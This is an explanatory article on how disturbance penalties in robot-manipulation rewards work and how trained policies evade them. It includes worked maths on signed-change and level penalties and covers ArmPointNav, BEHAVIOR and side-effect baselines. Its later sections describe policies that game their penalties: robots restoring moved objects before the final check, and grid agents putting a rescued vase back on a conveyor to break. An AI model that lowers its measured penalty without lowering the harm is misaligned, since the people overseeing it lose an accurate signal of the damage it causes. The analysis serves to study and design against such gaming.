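# Disturbance and contact penalties in robot manipulation rewards, and how policies evade them

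## Why robots are penalised for what they touch on the way to a goal

In robot manipulation, a mechanical arm or hand grasps and moves objects. Engineers often teach this by reinforcement learning, in which a robot attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm shifts the robot's behaviour towards whatever scored well. The score normally depends on whether the right object reached the right place, so an arm that knocks over a glass on the way can score as highly as one that reaches around it. Engineers therefore often deduct points for shifting other objects, pressing too hard, moving too fast or approaching from a bad angle. For each deduction, or penalty, they choose what to measure, what formula to use and when to apply it, and each of these choices can leave some harmful behaviour unpenalised.

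### Learning from reward

Training adjusts a policy, the rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. The policy works in short time steps. At each step it selects an action, the scene changes, and a program returns a number called the reward. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the reset of the scene to the end of the attempt. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the aim of training as the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

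r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward add less to the sum the later it arrives. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 adds about 4.5 if it arrives at step 80 and about 3.7 if it arrives at step 100.

To reward a finished task, the program needs a success check, which tests whether the goal condition holds, such as whether a mug is at its target position. *RoboReward* (2026) describes two common types of reward. A binary reward is 1 for a successful episode and 0 for any other, while a progress reward is a value between 0 and 1 that reflects how far the task has advanced. Neither includes a term for the robot's effects on the rest of the room.

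Most of this learning takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and the objects around it move. Simulators can run large batches of attempts in parallel, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes. Real robots cannot, and in *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) a person has to reset the robot by hand after every episode. That paper says learning from scratch on hardware is likely to be highly unsafe and slow.

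### The ArmPointNav task

The ArmPointNav task, introduced in *ManipulaTHOR* (Ehsani, Han and colleagues, 2021), shows what a reward of this kind leaves out. A simulated one-armed robot must fetch an object in a kitchen and carry it to a given point. It can roll forward 20 cm, turn by 45 degrees, move its wrist in 5 cm steps, and raise or lower its arm. Grasping is simplified so that a sphere at the end of the arm can pick up any object it overlaps. The episode ends when the object reaches its goal or after 200 steps.

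The reward at each step has four parts and includes no penalty for hitting a chair. The robot earns 10 for completing the task and 5 for picking up the object. The other two parts are how much closer the arm has come to the object since the previous step, and how much closer the object has come to its goal.

Ehsani and colleagues measured disturbance by reporting two success rates. The first counts every episode in which the object reached its target. The second, success without disturbance, counts only those in which the robot also did not collide with or move anything else. In unfamiliar kitchens with unfamiliar objects, their best policy scored 62.1% on the first and 32.7% on the second.

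Later that year, Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, improved the network, gave the robot more ways to move its arm and camera, and trained for 45 million steps instead of 20 million. Success rose to 82.7%, averaged over five training runs. Success without disturbance was 35.5%, counting only episodes where the combined distance of all the other objects from their starting positions was within about a centimetre at the end. The robot therefore reached the goal but left something out of place in about 47% of episodes, more than half of its successes.

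When Ni and colleagues reran the original design in the same setting, its success rate was 61.7%, and its rate of success without disturbance was 29.8%. The better agent gained 21 points on the first measure and fewer than 6 on the second, so most of its improvement came from finishing the task while moving other things.

In one example, a robot carries a silver pot from the stove to the dining table. On the way, it pushes a coffee maker and a toaster off the counter, then shoves the coffee maker across the kitchen, but the episode still counts as a full success.

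Discounting in the reward helps to explain such behaviour. Successful episodes in the original experiments lasted about 80 steps, and Ni and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99. A 20-step detour around a chair would cut the discounted value of the final reward from about 4.5 to 3.7. Pushing the chair aside does not lower the reward unless it slows the robot down. In another of their examples, the unpenalised agent bumped into chairs and a bowl for so long that it never picked up its mug. Disturbance in this task is thus partly a shortcut and partly clumsiness, which the reward discourages only when it wastes time.

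### Why simulation hides the cost

If a robot breaks a coffee maker in a real kitchen, somebody has to replace it, but a simulator puts it back on the counter at the next reset. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) points out that most simulators do not compute the damage, so a policy can succeed in simulation through actions that would be destructive in the real world.

Simulation is attractive because it is fast, but accurate collision detection slows it down. Ehsani and colleagues reached 300 frames per second on a machine that ran a simpler navigation task, with no arm and only rudimentary collision checks, at about 800. Developers who want robots to get more practice per day therefore have one reason to simplify or ignore contact.

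Scoring rules can also leave out disturbances. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that BEHAVIOR-1K, a large benchmark of simulated household chores, scores only the final states of the objects named in the goal, so a robot loses no points for dropping the chopping board or the knife on the floor while preparing vegetables.

Robots have improved a great deal since 2021, but they still often complete a task without doing it safely. The leading policies are now vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on simulated tabletop tasks against limits such as 200 newtons of contact force and 5 mm of movement for a bystander object. Fifteen succeeded in more than 90% of episodes but broke at least one limit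 in 18–28% of episodes. In simulated kitchens, policies broke a limit in 38% to 56% of their successful episodes. The best performer there succeeded in 81.9% of episodes, compared with 43.1% for the weakest in its comparison group, but was no safer.

Clutter makes the problem worse. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) placed 6 to 15 obstacles in the arm's path. The best of three policies succeeded in 61% of episodes, but succeeded without a collision in only 48%. In Balaji and colleagues' benchmark, a policy opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts but avoided damage in 4%.

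These percentages are not comparable because each group set different limits. Li and colleagues counted a sustained push of more than 10 newtons against furniture as a collision, while Fan and colleagues used a force limit of 200 newtons. Most of the newer policies learned by imitating demonstrations. The two in the tabletop comparison that were also trained with reinforcement learning stayed within the limits in 76.4% and 78.2% of episodes, ranking fifteenth and tenth among the 18.

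### What a penalty can measure

Forbidding all contact would be too strict. Rasouli and colleagues note that a robot picking something up from a bed will touch the mattress, and in a crowded space a robot may have to move one object to reach another. *Back to the Future* (2026) tested retrieval from cabinets holding up to 20 objects. A planner that kept 5 mm clear of everything could retrieve fewer objects as the clutter grew, while one that pulled the target straight out often succeeded but caused substantial disturbance.

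Designers therefore penalise some measurable quantity that tends to accompany harm. Four are common:

- Displacement is the distance of a non-target object (any object the task does not ask the robot to move) from where it stood at the start of the episode.
- Speed is how fast the arm or hand travels, and it stands for how hard a collision would be.
- Contact force is the force between the robot and its surroundings, as the simulator or a sensor reports it.
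- Approach direction is the angle from which the hand comes towards an object, which determines what lies in its way and which part it meets first.

For the same event, a penalty on contact force can be large while a penalty on displacement is small, or the reverse. A glass that the arm squeezes against a wall is under a large force but barely moves, while an empty carton can slide the length of a table under a very small force.

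### Penalties, termination rules, constraints and metrics

Once designers have a measurement, they can use it in four ways, and the difference matters for what a policy learns.

A penalty is a negative term in the reward, which discourages a behaviour without making it impossible. Ni and colleagues later added a disturbance penalty, which lowers the reward when the robot displaces non-target objects, and Balaji and colleagues subtract an amount proportional to the damage that their software estimates. Some designers scale down the reward instead. *ClutterDexGrasp* (2025), a system for grasping with a robotic hand, multiplies the reward by a factor that falls as the hand gets closer to any non-target object. With either method, a policy can still score higher by disturbing objects, for example if knocking over a cup subtracts 1 from the reward but saves enough time to add 2.

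A termination rule ends the episode when a specified event occurs. *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026) describes such a rule for sessions in which a person controls the robot remotely. Recording stops when the task succeeds, when time runs out, or after a failure that can't be undone, such as objects falling off the table. In reinforcement learning, ending the episode means the robot loses any reward it could still have earned, so the size of this penalty depends on when the event happens.

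A constraint limits the expected total cost, and the policy is trained to earn the most reward within that limit, called the cost budget. Ni and colleagues tried this too, with a budget of zero for expected disturbance. The budget applies to an average over many episodes, so a single bad episode does not necessarily exceed it.

An evaluation metric only describes how a policy behaved. Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, proposed a "do no harm" test that an agent must pass to score above zero. They argued that a robot that finishes its task but makes a mess of the room should not count as successful. The test can check whether non-task objects have moved, or how much force or acceleration they underwent. The 35.5% in ArmPointNav is also an evaluation metric, and it had no influence on the agent's training.

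A policy can have few unsafe successes because it rarely succeeds at all. In the kitchen tests by Fan and colleagues, the policy with the fewest unsafe successes (12.3% of episodes) also had the lowest success rate (32.4%), so 38% of its successes were unsafe.

An estimate of damage can be used to penalise a policy during training as well as to test it. When Balaji and colleagues turned their damage estimate into a penalty and trained a policy from scratch to place a plate, the rate of safe completion rose from almost zero to more than 80%. This is good evidence that a penalty can change behaviour, but they used the same damage model for the penalty and the test, so the test could not detect any harm that the model misses.

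### What counts as evasion

Evasion means lowering the penalty without lowering the harm it stands for. A driver who slows down only for speed cameras gets fewer fines but drives just as dangerously between them. Similarly, a kitchen robot penalised for moving a glass sideways might learn to crush it in place. The robot doesn't need to intend to cheat, because training favours whatever scores well, which can include harmful movements that incur no penalty.

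A penalty that is too small leads to damage similar to that caused by evasion, but for a different reason. A courier firm may double-park all day and pay the fines because legal parking would cost more. Similarly, a robot with a weak penalty keeps incurring it, and the penalty is recorded accurately, so increasing it should reduce the harm. A policy that evades the penalty no longer does what is penalised, so its recorded penalty is already low and increasing the penalty will not protect the glass.

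Other policies try to avoid disturbing objects but fail, rather than evading the penalty or accepting it as worthwhile. Ni and colleagues found that their agents often disturbed objects because the arm could not move freely enough, or because the camera could not tilt to show what the arm might hit. With these extra movements available, the penalised agent's rate of success without disturbance rose from 26.2% to 29.7% in the kitchens they used for tuning. Improving the penalty alone might not have produced this gain.

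By this definition, the agent that swept the toaster off the counter did not evade a disturbance penalty, because its reward didn't contain one. To demonstrate evasion, an experimenter needs a policy trained under a penalty and a separate measurement, independent of that penalty, showing that the harm has not fallen. A gap in the penalty's formula is weaker evidence, because it shows that a policy could lower its penalty in a harmful way, but not whether training would produce such a policy.

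## Penalties on moving other objects

A disturbance penalty usually charges for displacement, the straight-line distance of an object from its starting position. If d is the combined displacement of all non-target objects, designers can charge for it in three ways:

- A level penalty subtracts λd at every step, so the robot keeps paying for as long as anything is out of place.
- A signed-change penalty subtracts λ times any increase in d since the previous step, and adds λ times any decrease.
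- A final-state penalty subtracts λd once, at the last step.

The designer sets λ (lambda), the penalty per metre. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares two reward designs in a locomotion task, one that rewards the value of a quantity at each step and one that rewards its improvement.

Ni and colleagues used the signed-change penalty for the ArmPointNav task:

r′ = r + λ(d before − d now)

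Here r is the original reward for the step and r′ is the new one. The researchers set λ to 15 after trying several values in the kitchens they used for tuning. A metre of displacement therefore subtracts as much reward as the robot can get by picking up the object and finishing the task.

With this penalty, a small disturbance can still give a higher return than avoiding it. The 20-step detour around a chair, described earlier, reduces discounted reward by about 0.8. Pushing the chair aside at step 40 reduces it by about 10 per metre the chair moves. Counting only the goal reward, the detour is better if the push would move the chair more than about 8 cm. A robot that pushes the chair 5 cm is accepting the penalty rather than evading it.

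### The cost of moving a vase

Suppose a robot moves a vase 0.3 m at step 10. In one episode it puts the vase back at step 30, and in another it leaves the vase there until the episode ends at step 200.

With the signed-change penalty and λ = 15, moving the vase reduces the reward by 15 × 0.3 = 4.5, and putting it back adds 4.5. Without discounting, the two cancel out. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss at step 10 becomes 4.5 × 0.99¹⁰, or 4.07, and the gain at step 30 becomes 4.5 × 0.99³⁰, or 3.33. The policy therefore loses 0.74 in total if it puts the vase back and 4.07 if it doesn't.

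A level penalty deducts 4.5 for each step a vase is out of place, which is 20 steps for the returned vase and 191 for the abandoned one. A final-state penalty deducts nothing for the returned vase and 4.5 for the abandoned one. Discounting over 200 steps reduces that 4.5 to 0.60.

| Penalty (λ = 15) | Returned, no discount | Abandoned, no discount | Returned, γ = 0.99 | Abandoned, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
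| Level | 90 | 859.5 | 74.1 | 347.3 |
| Signed change | 0 | 4.5 | 0.74 | 4.07 |
| Final state | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.60 |

A level penalty of this size would far exceed a goal reward of 10, so a designer would choose a much smaller λ. The ratio between the two episodes is more informative than the totals. With discounting, the penalty for returning the vase is 21% of the penalty for abandoning it under the level design and 18% under the signed-change design, so the two designs are closer in this example than their formulas suggest.

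The discounted value of the final-state penalty falls as the episode gets longer. The penalty for the abandoned vase would be 2.0 if the episode ended at step 80, compared with 0.60 at step 200. A robot about to finish its task gains nothing by waiting, since its goal reward shrinks at the same rate, but a robot with no prospect of finishing can reduce its penalty by letting the episode continue.

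### Why the charges cancel

Let d₀ be the displacement at the start, d₁ the displacement after the first step, and dₙ the displacement after the last. Without discounting, the signed-change terms add up to:

λ(d₀ − d₁) + λ(d₁ − d₂) + λ(d₂ − d₃) + … + λ(dₙ₋₁ − dₙ)

This is a telescoping sum. Every displacement between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so the −λd₁ in the first bracket cancels the +λd₁ in the second, and so on. Only λd₀ − λdₙ remains. Nothing has moved at the start, so d₀ is zero and the total is −λdₙ, where dₙ is the final displacement.

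Ni and colleagues point out this result and describe their objective as the original task with a soft constraint on the final displacement. They wanted robots to be able to move an obstacle temporarily, since some tasks require it. Their trained agents did sometimes put objects back.

Discounting prevents an exact cancellation because it gives each step a different weight. Collecting the terms for each displacement gives the total cost:

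λγⁿdₙ + (1 − γ)λ(γd₁ + γ²d₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹dₙ₋₁)

The first term is the discounted final-state penalty. The second is a level penalty on all the earlier steps, multiplied by 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. For the returned vase, the first term is zero and the second is 0.01 times 74.1, which gives the 0.74 in the table. For the abandoned vase, the terms are 0.60 and 3.47.

Discounting thus makes the signed-change penalty act like a small per-step penalty on objects that are out of place. The robot would lose 0.04 if it returned the vase after one step and 3.46 if it waited until step 199, nearly as much as if it abandoned the vase. The total penalty depends on how long the vase is away and how far it is from its starting point, and handling it roughly during that time adds nothing.

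### The link to potential-based shaping

The same cancellation appears in research on reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. If an agent earns a bonus for every step towards a goal and loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect the bonus indefinitely by going round in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe form in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state of the environment a number called its potential, written Φ (phi), and adds this to the reward at each step:

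γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

They proved that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged, and that any other kind may change it unless the designer knows more about the task. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the intuition that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, so the extra rewards cancel out of the total.

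If the potential Φ is −λd, the exact shaping term is λ(d before − γ × d now), which is Ni and colleagues' formula with an extra γ. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) split this term into the plain change in potential, which Ni and colleagues used, and (γ − 1)Φ(next state). For a vase 0.3 m out of place, the second part adds 0.045 to the reward at every step. Over the 20 steps before the robot returns the vase, these additions have a discounted value of 0.74, exactly the net penalty for moving and returning the vase under Ni and colleagues' formula, so exact shaping would reduce that penalty to zero.

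A disturbance penalty is meant to change the best policy. Potential-based shaping usually leaves that policy unchanged, but can alter it when episodes end after a finite number of steps. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the shaping rewards over such an episode sum to two terms, one from the potential of the starting state and one from the discounted potential of the last state. The agent's actions can't affect the starting state, but they influence the last one, so its potential can change which policy is best.

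Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With no discounting, shaping raises their returns to 110 and 1,000, so the agent should now choose the ending that earns nothing. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

In a disturbance penalty, that remedy would remove the deterrent. The last step would add back 4.5 for a vase still standing 0.3 m from its place, and with exact shaping, abandoning the vase would carry no net penalty, the same as returning it. Ni and colleagues' penalty deters because it keeps the final potential at −λdₙ, so an episode that ends with the vase out of place scores lower than one that ends with it in place. Apart from the small recurring penalty that discounting adds, the penalty affects the best policy only through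 that final term.

When Ni and colleagues added the penalty partway through training, agents succeeded while moving other objects by no more than a centimetre in total in 46.5% of episodes, compared with 35.5% for agents that trained equally long without it. With an allowance of a metre, the penalised agents' success rate was around 80%, so about a third of their episodes ended in success with a combined displacement of between a centimetre and a metre.

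A final-state penalty could give the same incentive with a simpler formula, but the signed-change version gives earlier feedback. It lowers the reward at the step when the arm hits the vase, whereas a final-state penalty might arrive 190 steps later, after many other actions that could have caused it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments show that such differences affect training. They trained agents to cross small grids, some of which contained lava, and added a shaping reward based on a potential equal to minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled by the starting distance. The shaping left the best policy essentially unchanged but more than doubled deaths in lava early in training.

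They also tested a bonus that rewarded progress without penalizing retreat, and none of the 20 runs with it learned the task. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares could earn about as much as reaching the goal. A disturbance reward would have the same flaw if it rewarded robots for putting objects back without penalizing them for moving the objects in the first place. At 15 per metre, a robot would earn 4.5 each time it moved the vase away and back. The signed-change penalty prevents this because a robot can only regain reward it has already lost.

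### What the current state can reveal

In reinforcement learning, the state describes the scene at one moment. In Ni and colleagues' task, it contains the positions of the robot, the goal and all the obstacles. These positions alone are not enough to calculate displacement, because a bowl at the edge of the counter has the same current position whether it started there or the robot pushed it there.

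The reward code must therefore store three coordinates for each object's starting position. With these added to the state, it can calculate a level or final-state penalty from the current state alone. Calculating a signed-change penalty also requires the previous state.

A reward that depends only on the current and starting arrangements of objects can reflect which objects are out of place, and how far and in which direction each is from its starting position. If the state includes velocities or contact forces, the reward can also depend on how fast an object is moving or how hard the arm is pressing at that instant. It can't depend on path properties, which are facts about how an episode went that its final state does not reveal. For example, once a displaced vase is back in its place, the reward is the same as if the vase had never moved.

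A level penalty partly overcomes this by adding up measurements taken during the trip, so its total reflects how far the vase was from its place and for how long. Different disturbances can still produce the same total. Without discounting, a vase that spends 20 steps 0.3 m from its place receives the same penalty as one that spends 10 steps 0.6 m away.

The signed-change penalty leaves more movement unpenalized. If a robot has moved the vase 0.3 m and then drags it in a full circle around its starting point, the vase travels another 1.9 m but d stays at 0.3 m. The signed-change penalty is therefore zero at every step of the circle, and the level penalty is the same as if the vase stood still. The formula permits this movement, but Ni and colleagues did not report a policy that learned it.

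The sum would still telescope if the potential depended on more of the past. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extended the potential to depend on every state the agent has visited, and found that the best policy still does not change. Information is lost because d keeps only the starting positions from the past. If the potential were instead the total distance each object has travelled, the sum would also telescope, but the potential's final value would include the whole journey. Path-length penalties are based on this idea.

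The robot has less information than the program that scores it. Ni and colleagues' agent received the distance to its goal and depth images from its own camera, but not the objects' positions. To avoid or undo a disturbance, it had to infer from past images where the objects were. Ni and colleagues gave it a network with memory, and in some runs also trained it to predict whether its next action would increase the combined displacement by a millimetre or more. Examples of harmful actions were relatively scarce, since about 90% of actions during training caused no disturbance.

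### Harm without displacement

Ni and colleagues chose to measure displacement rather than collisions partly because it takes little computation. The simulator already records where objects are, whereas detecting collisions requires measuring contact forces. They acknowledge that a collision doesn't always cause a disturbance, since a robot can drive into a wall without moving it.

Their d also omits some changes to objects that do move, because it compares positions and ignores orientation. If a cylindrical vase 20 cm tall and 8 cm wide tips over, its centre moves about 15 cm, and the penalty is 2.3 at λ = 15 before discounting. Sliding the vase 15 cm upright would incur about the same penalty. If the simulator instead records the centre of the base, that point moves less than 6 cm and the penalty for the fall is about 0.85. A robot could also push the fallen vase until its centre was 6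 cm directly below its original position. The final penalty would then be 0.9, although the vase would still be on its side.

Other changes can incur no penalty. A robot can turn a pan on the spot until its handle sticks out over the edge of the stove, without moving the pan's centre. It can tilt a full mug, spill the coffee and put the mug back where it stood. It can also crack a glass by squeezing it in place. In each case the final displacement is zero, and for the pan and the glass it can be zero at every step. These cases follow from the formula. Showing that training produces them would require measuring orientation, liquid or damage separately.

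Some simulators store information that would make such measurements possible. Stanford's *Extended States and Logic States*, part of the documentation for the household simulator iGibson 2.0, lists temperature, wetness and cleanliness among the properties of each object. These properties can show what happened earlier in the episode. For example, if the robot spills water on a book and then puts the glass back in its place, the book is still wet, so a penalty based on the final state could include the spill, though one based only on positions could not.

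### Kinematic and logical disarrangement

*BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 100 simulated household activities, defines two metrics of disturbance. Kinematic disarrangement is the displacement that the robot causes. Logical disarrangement is the amount of change in the scene's logical state, a set of true-or-false facts such as whether an apple is on the table or the stove is on. Either metric can be accumulated over time, which includes changes along the way, or calculated as the difference between two moments, such as the start and the end.

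According to Stanford's *Metrics* page, the benchmark's software reports kinematic disarrangement for each step, as a sum of absolute values over time, and relative to the start. It reports logical disarrangement relative to the start, along with totals of objects and states. The standard output therefore covers both the path and the end state for movement, but only the end state for logical changes, so the relative logical score returns to zero if a robot turns the stove on and then off again.

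If accumulated kinematic disarrangement sums the distance an object moves at each step, a vase that the robot moves 0.3 m and then returns scores 0.6 m, while a vase it moves 0.3 m and leaves there scores 0.3 m. Their final displacements from the starting position are zero and 0.3 m. The returned vase scores worse on the accumulated measure because moving it back adds distance instead of subtracting it. Used alone as a penalty, this measure would discourage a robot from putting objects back.

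Stanford's logical disarrangement metric measures movement more coarsely than kinematic disarrangement, counting all the changes in an object's position as a single unit. A vase that ends up on the floor adds one unit, whether the robot set it down gently or knocked it off the table. A vase that slides 0.3 m along the table may add nothing if its logical relations to other objects stay the same. But the metric registers a soaked book or a stove left on, which kinematic disarrangement would miss.

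Unlike Ni and colleagues' d, both definitions count the objects that the task requires the robot to move. A robot that puts away toys must cause some disarrangement, so zero would be the wrong target. Srivastava and colleagues instead compare robots with people, using 500 demonstrations that they recorded in virtual reality. A robot that causes much more disarrangement than a person doing the same activity has probably moved things unnecessarily.

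Both metrics are used for evaluation. When Srivastava and colleagues trained agents on the BEHAVIOR activities, they rewarded them only for meeting goal conditions. Stanford advises against computing some of the metrics during training because they slow the simulator. Disarrangement has little or no role in more recent competitions based on the benchmark. For its 2025 challenge, Stanford listed simulated time, distance travelled and hand movement as secondary metrics, but not disarrangement. In 2026, it ranked entries by average task success, with partial credit for goal conditions met.

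## Moving an object and putting it back before the check

Ni and colleagues found that the agents they had fine-tuned with the signed-change penalty sometimes moved an object and later returned it to roughly where it had been. This behaviour, called restoration, occurred in about 5% of episodes in kitchens the agents had not seen during training.

The researchers deliberately compare positions only at the start and end of an episode so that a robot can temporarily move an object that blocks its way, which they call a practical necessity for some tasks. Moving an object back nearly cancels the penalty for moving it away, so returning the vase in the earlier example cuts the total penalty from 4.07 to 0.74.

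Fetching something from a crowded shelf is one such task. In *Neural Rearrangement Planning for Object Retrieval from Confined Spaces* (2024), one network picks an obstacle to move, another picks a new place for it, and the process repeats until the robot can reach its target. A ban on moving other objects would make the task impossible. Ni and colleagues' penalty would let the robot move the obstacles but would also give it a reason to put them back. The 2024 system's procedure does not include that step.

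The 5% figure has no matching rate for agents trained without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour the penalty caused. A clumsy robot might push a chair away and later knock it back by accident. It is also unclear how much restoring objects contributed to the penalty's benefit. If every restoration ended in success within the one-centimetre tolerance, restorations would make up about one in nine of the penalised agents' successes without disturbance, and could account for up to almost half of the 11-point gain over agents trained without the penalty.

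### The case against checking only the end

A check on final positions gives the same result for a robot that never touched a cup and one that dropped the cup and put it back, so an episode in which harm occurred can pass. Ni and colleagues motivate their own work by warning that breaking objects, damaging robots and harming people are unacceptable in the real world. A robot can do all of these things in the middle of an episode, and returning the object afterwards doesn't undo them.

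Success checks can have the same weakness. *Unifying Perception and Action* (2025) includes a task in which a robot must collect red and blue blocks from two towels, put them all on a plate, and then return each block to its own towel. As stated, the success condition is only that the final arrangement matches the initial one, so a robot that never moved would pass. *VIMA* (2022) has a similar task, but its success condition also requires the robot to arrange the objects to match a picture before restoring them, so a robot that never moved would fail.

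### Five objects returned to their places

Suppose a robot has to reach a pot at the back of a counter. It moves whatever is in front of the pot by 0.3 m and puts it back 20 steps later. In each of the following cases, the object's final displacement is zero if it has stopped moving by the last step.

An empty cup is the easiest case. If the robot gently moves it and later puts it back, the kitchen is unchanged and nobody is worse off.

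If the cup is full, some of the coffee may spill when the robot lifts it, and putting the cup back doesn't undo the spill.

With a stack of three plates, the penalty depends partly on luck. If the robot slides the stack aside by its bottom plate, the plates may topple. Three plates that each end up half a metre from where they started would incur a penalty of 22.5 at λ = 15, before discounting. If the plates stay up, the robot slides them back and receives only a small penalty, and no harm has occurred in that episode. The danger becomes visible only over many episodes, as the average penalty rises with the number of topples. Even then, the penalty per metre is unrelated to the price of the plates.

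Suppose somebody reaches for the cup during the 20 steps while it is away. They find it missing, or they have to pull their hand back from the robot's moving arm. Once the cup is back, inspecting the objects in the kitchen would not reveal that this happened.

The robot may also knock the cup over, snap off its handle and set it upright in its original place. Anyone looking at the cup can see that it is broken, but a program that compares only the position of its centre will miss the damage. Most simulators do not compute damage, as Balaji and colleagues pointed out, so the cup might not even break during training.

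### When restoration is evasion

To separate these cases, we can compare an episode in which the robot moved an object and put it back with one in which it completed the same task without touching the object. The final displacement is the same in both, so the penalty is also the same, apart from the small amount that discounting adds. If the harm is the same too, as with the empty cup, the robot has repaired what it did and the low penalty is accurate. If moving and returning the object caused more harm, the harm depends on the path, and putting the object back is evasion because it removes the penalty but not the harm.

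The remedy depends on whether the harm lasts until the episode ends. Spilled coffee and a snapped handle do, so a program could penalize them by checking the final state for wetness or damage as well as position. The interrupted reach is a property of the path, not the final state, so the program would have to measure something while the cup was away.

Putting an object back can also be partly repair and partly evasion. If a robot spills a cup of coffee and then returns the cup to its original place, the cup is at least out of someone's way, but the penalty falls as if the spill had also been undone.

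In some cases, putting the object back would even increase the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot has a 2% chance of cracking a glass each time it moves it. Moving the glass aside and then back raises the chance of a crack to just under 4%. For a glass moved 0.3 m, putting it back would cut the penalty from 4.07 to 0.74 while almost doubling the chance of a crack. The chance of damage would also rise for any other risk that comes with each movement.

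Ni and colleagues found evidence that trained policies restore objects, but it is unclear whether this was evasion. They reported where objects ended up. They did not report how hard the robot hit them or whether they would have broken, so the result does not show whether the policies caused harm that the penalty missed. A record of contact forces during the episodes in which the robot restored objects would help to settle this.

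A displacement penalty that lets the robot put an object back can be reasonable if other terms, such as a penalty on force, cover the other harms. The displacement penalty then only has to discourage untidiness, which putting the object back fixes. But Ni and colleagues' reward had no such terms, so nothing else in it discouraged rough handling before the object was put back.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

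Researchers who study side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes while pursuing its task, call this behaviour offsetting. An agent offsets when it undoes the outcomes of its own earlier actions. The best-known example comes from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018). A vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The agent should then leave the vase alone, but under some penalties it collects the points and puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks.

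The cause is the baseline, the scene with which the penalty compares the current one. At each step, the agent loses an amount proportional to the difference between the two. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the scene as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the scene as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
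- The stepwise inaction baseline is the scene as it would be now if the agent had done nothing at its last step.

The inaction baseline treats a rescued vase as a side effect for the rest of the episode, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Suppose the penalty for this difference is 1 point per step and the episode lasts 20 steps. An agent that rescues the vase at step 2 and leaves it safe loses 18 points over the remaining steps and finishes with 32. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks at step 6, by which time it would have broken anyway, the agent loses only 4 points and finishes with 46.

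Krakovna and colleagues observed this behaviour in simple agents trained on a small grid. They averaged the scores over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 was the best behaviour and 0 meant a broken vase. Agents with no side-effect penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline and a penalty based on how much harder it had become to return to the baseline scene, they scored 0, so the penalty caused the damage it was designed to prevent. The agents did well when the penalty counted only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the rescue incurred no penalty and the agents had nothing to offset.

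Ni and colleagues' penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, but two features of their task prevent a similar failure. The penalty does not count displacement of the pot, which the robot has to deliver, so carrying it back to the stove would recover no reward. The episode also ends soon after the pot arrives.

A starting-state baseline causes a different problem when someone other than the robot also moves objects. If a person picks up a cup to drink from it, the cup's displacement rises and the robot's reward falls, although the robot did nothing. The robot could recover the reward by taking the cup away and putting it back on the counter. Nobody else moved objects in Ni and colleagues' kitchens, so their agents could not have learned this. However, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with a starting-state baseline in a grid modelled on a sushi restaurant, and some of them took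 a dish off the belt before a customer could eat it.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove the incentive to offset. It penalizes each change once, when the change happens, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it later. Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the rescued vase alone under this baseline. However, it also discourages useful restoration. With a penalty on displacement from a stepwise baseline and λ = 15, moving a cup 0.3 m aside would incur a penalty of 4.5, and moving it back would incur another 4.5.

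The table shows the behaviour each baseline encourages. The vase column is based on the grid experiments, and the other two columns follow from the formulas when the penalty measures displacement.

| Baseline | Vase the robot took off the belt | Cup the robot moved aside | Cup a person picked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Leave it safe | Put it back | Take it back |
| Inaction | Return it to the belt | Put it back | Leave it |
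| Stepwise inaction | Leave it safe | Leave it aside | Leave it |

A household robot should leave the vase safe, put back the cup it moved, and leave the person's cup alone. None of the baselines encourages all three.

### Which changes a robot should undo

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) gives an example in which offsetting is plainly good. An agent opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house. Closing the door is offsetting because it undoes the agent's own action.

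The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door, even if the penalty includes a forecast of later effects. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gets no reward for preventing it. In the inaction baseline, the agent never opened the door and the vase is intact, so the agent does better by closing the door.

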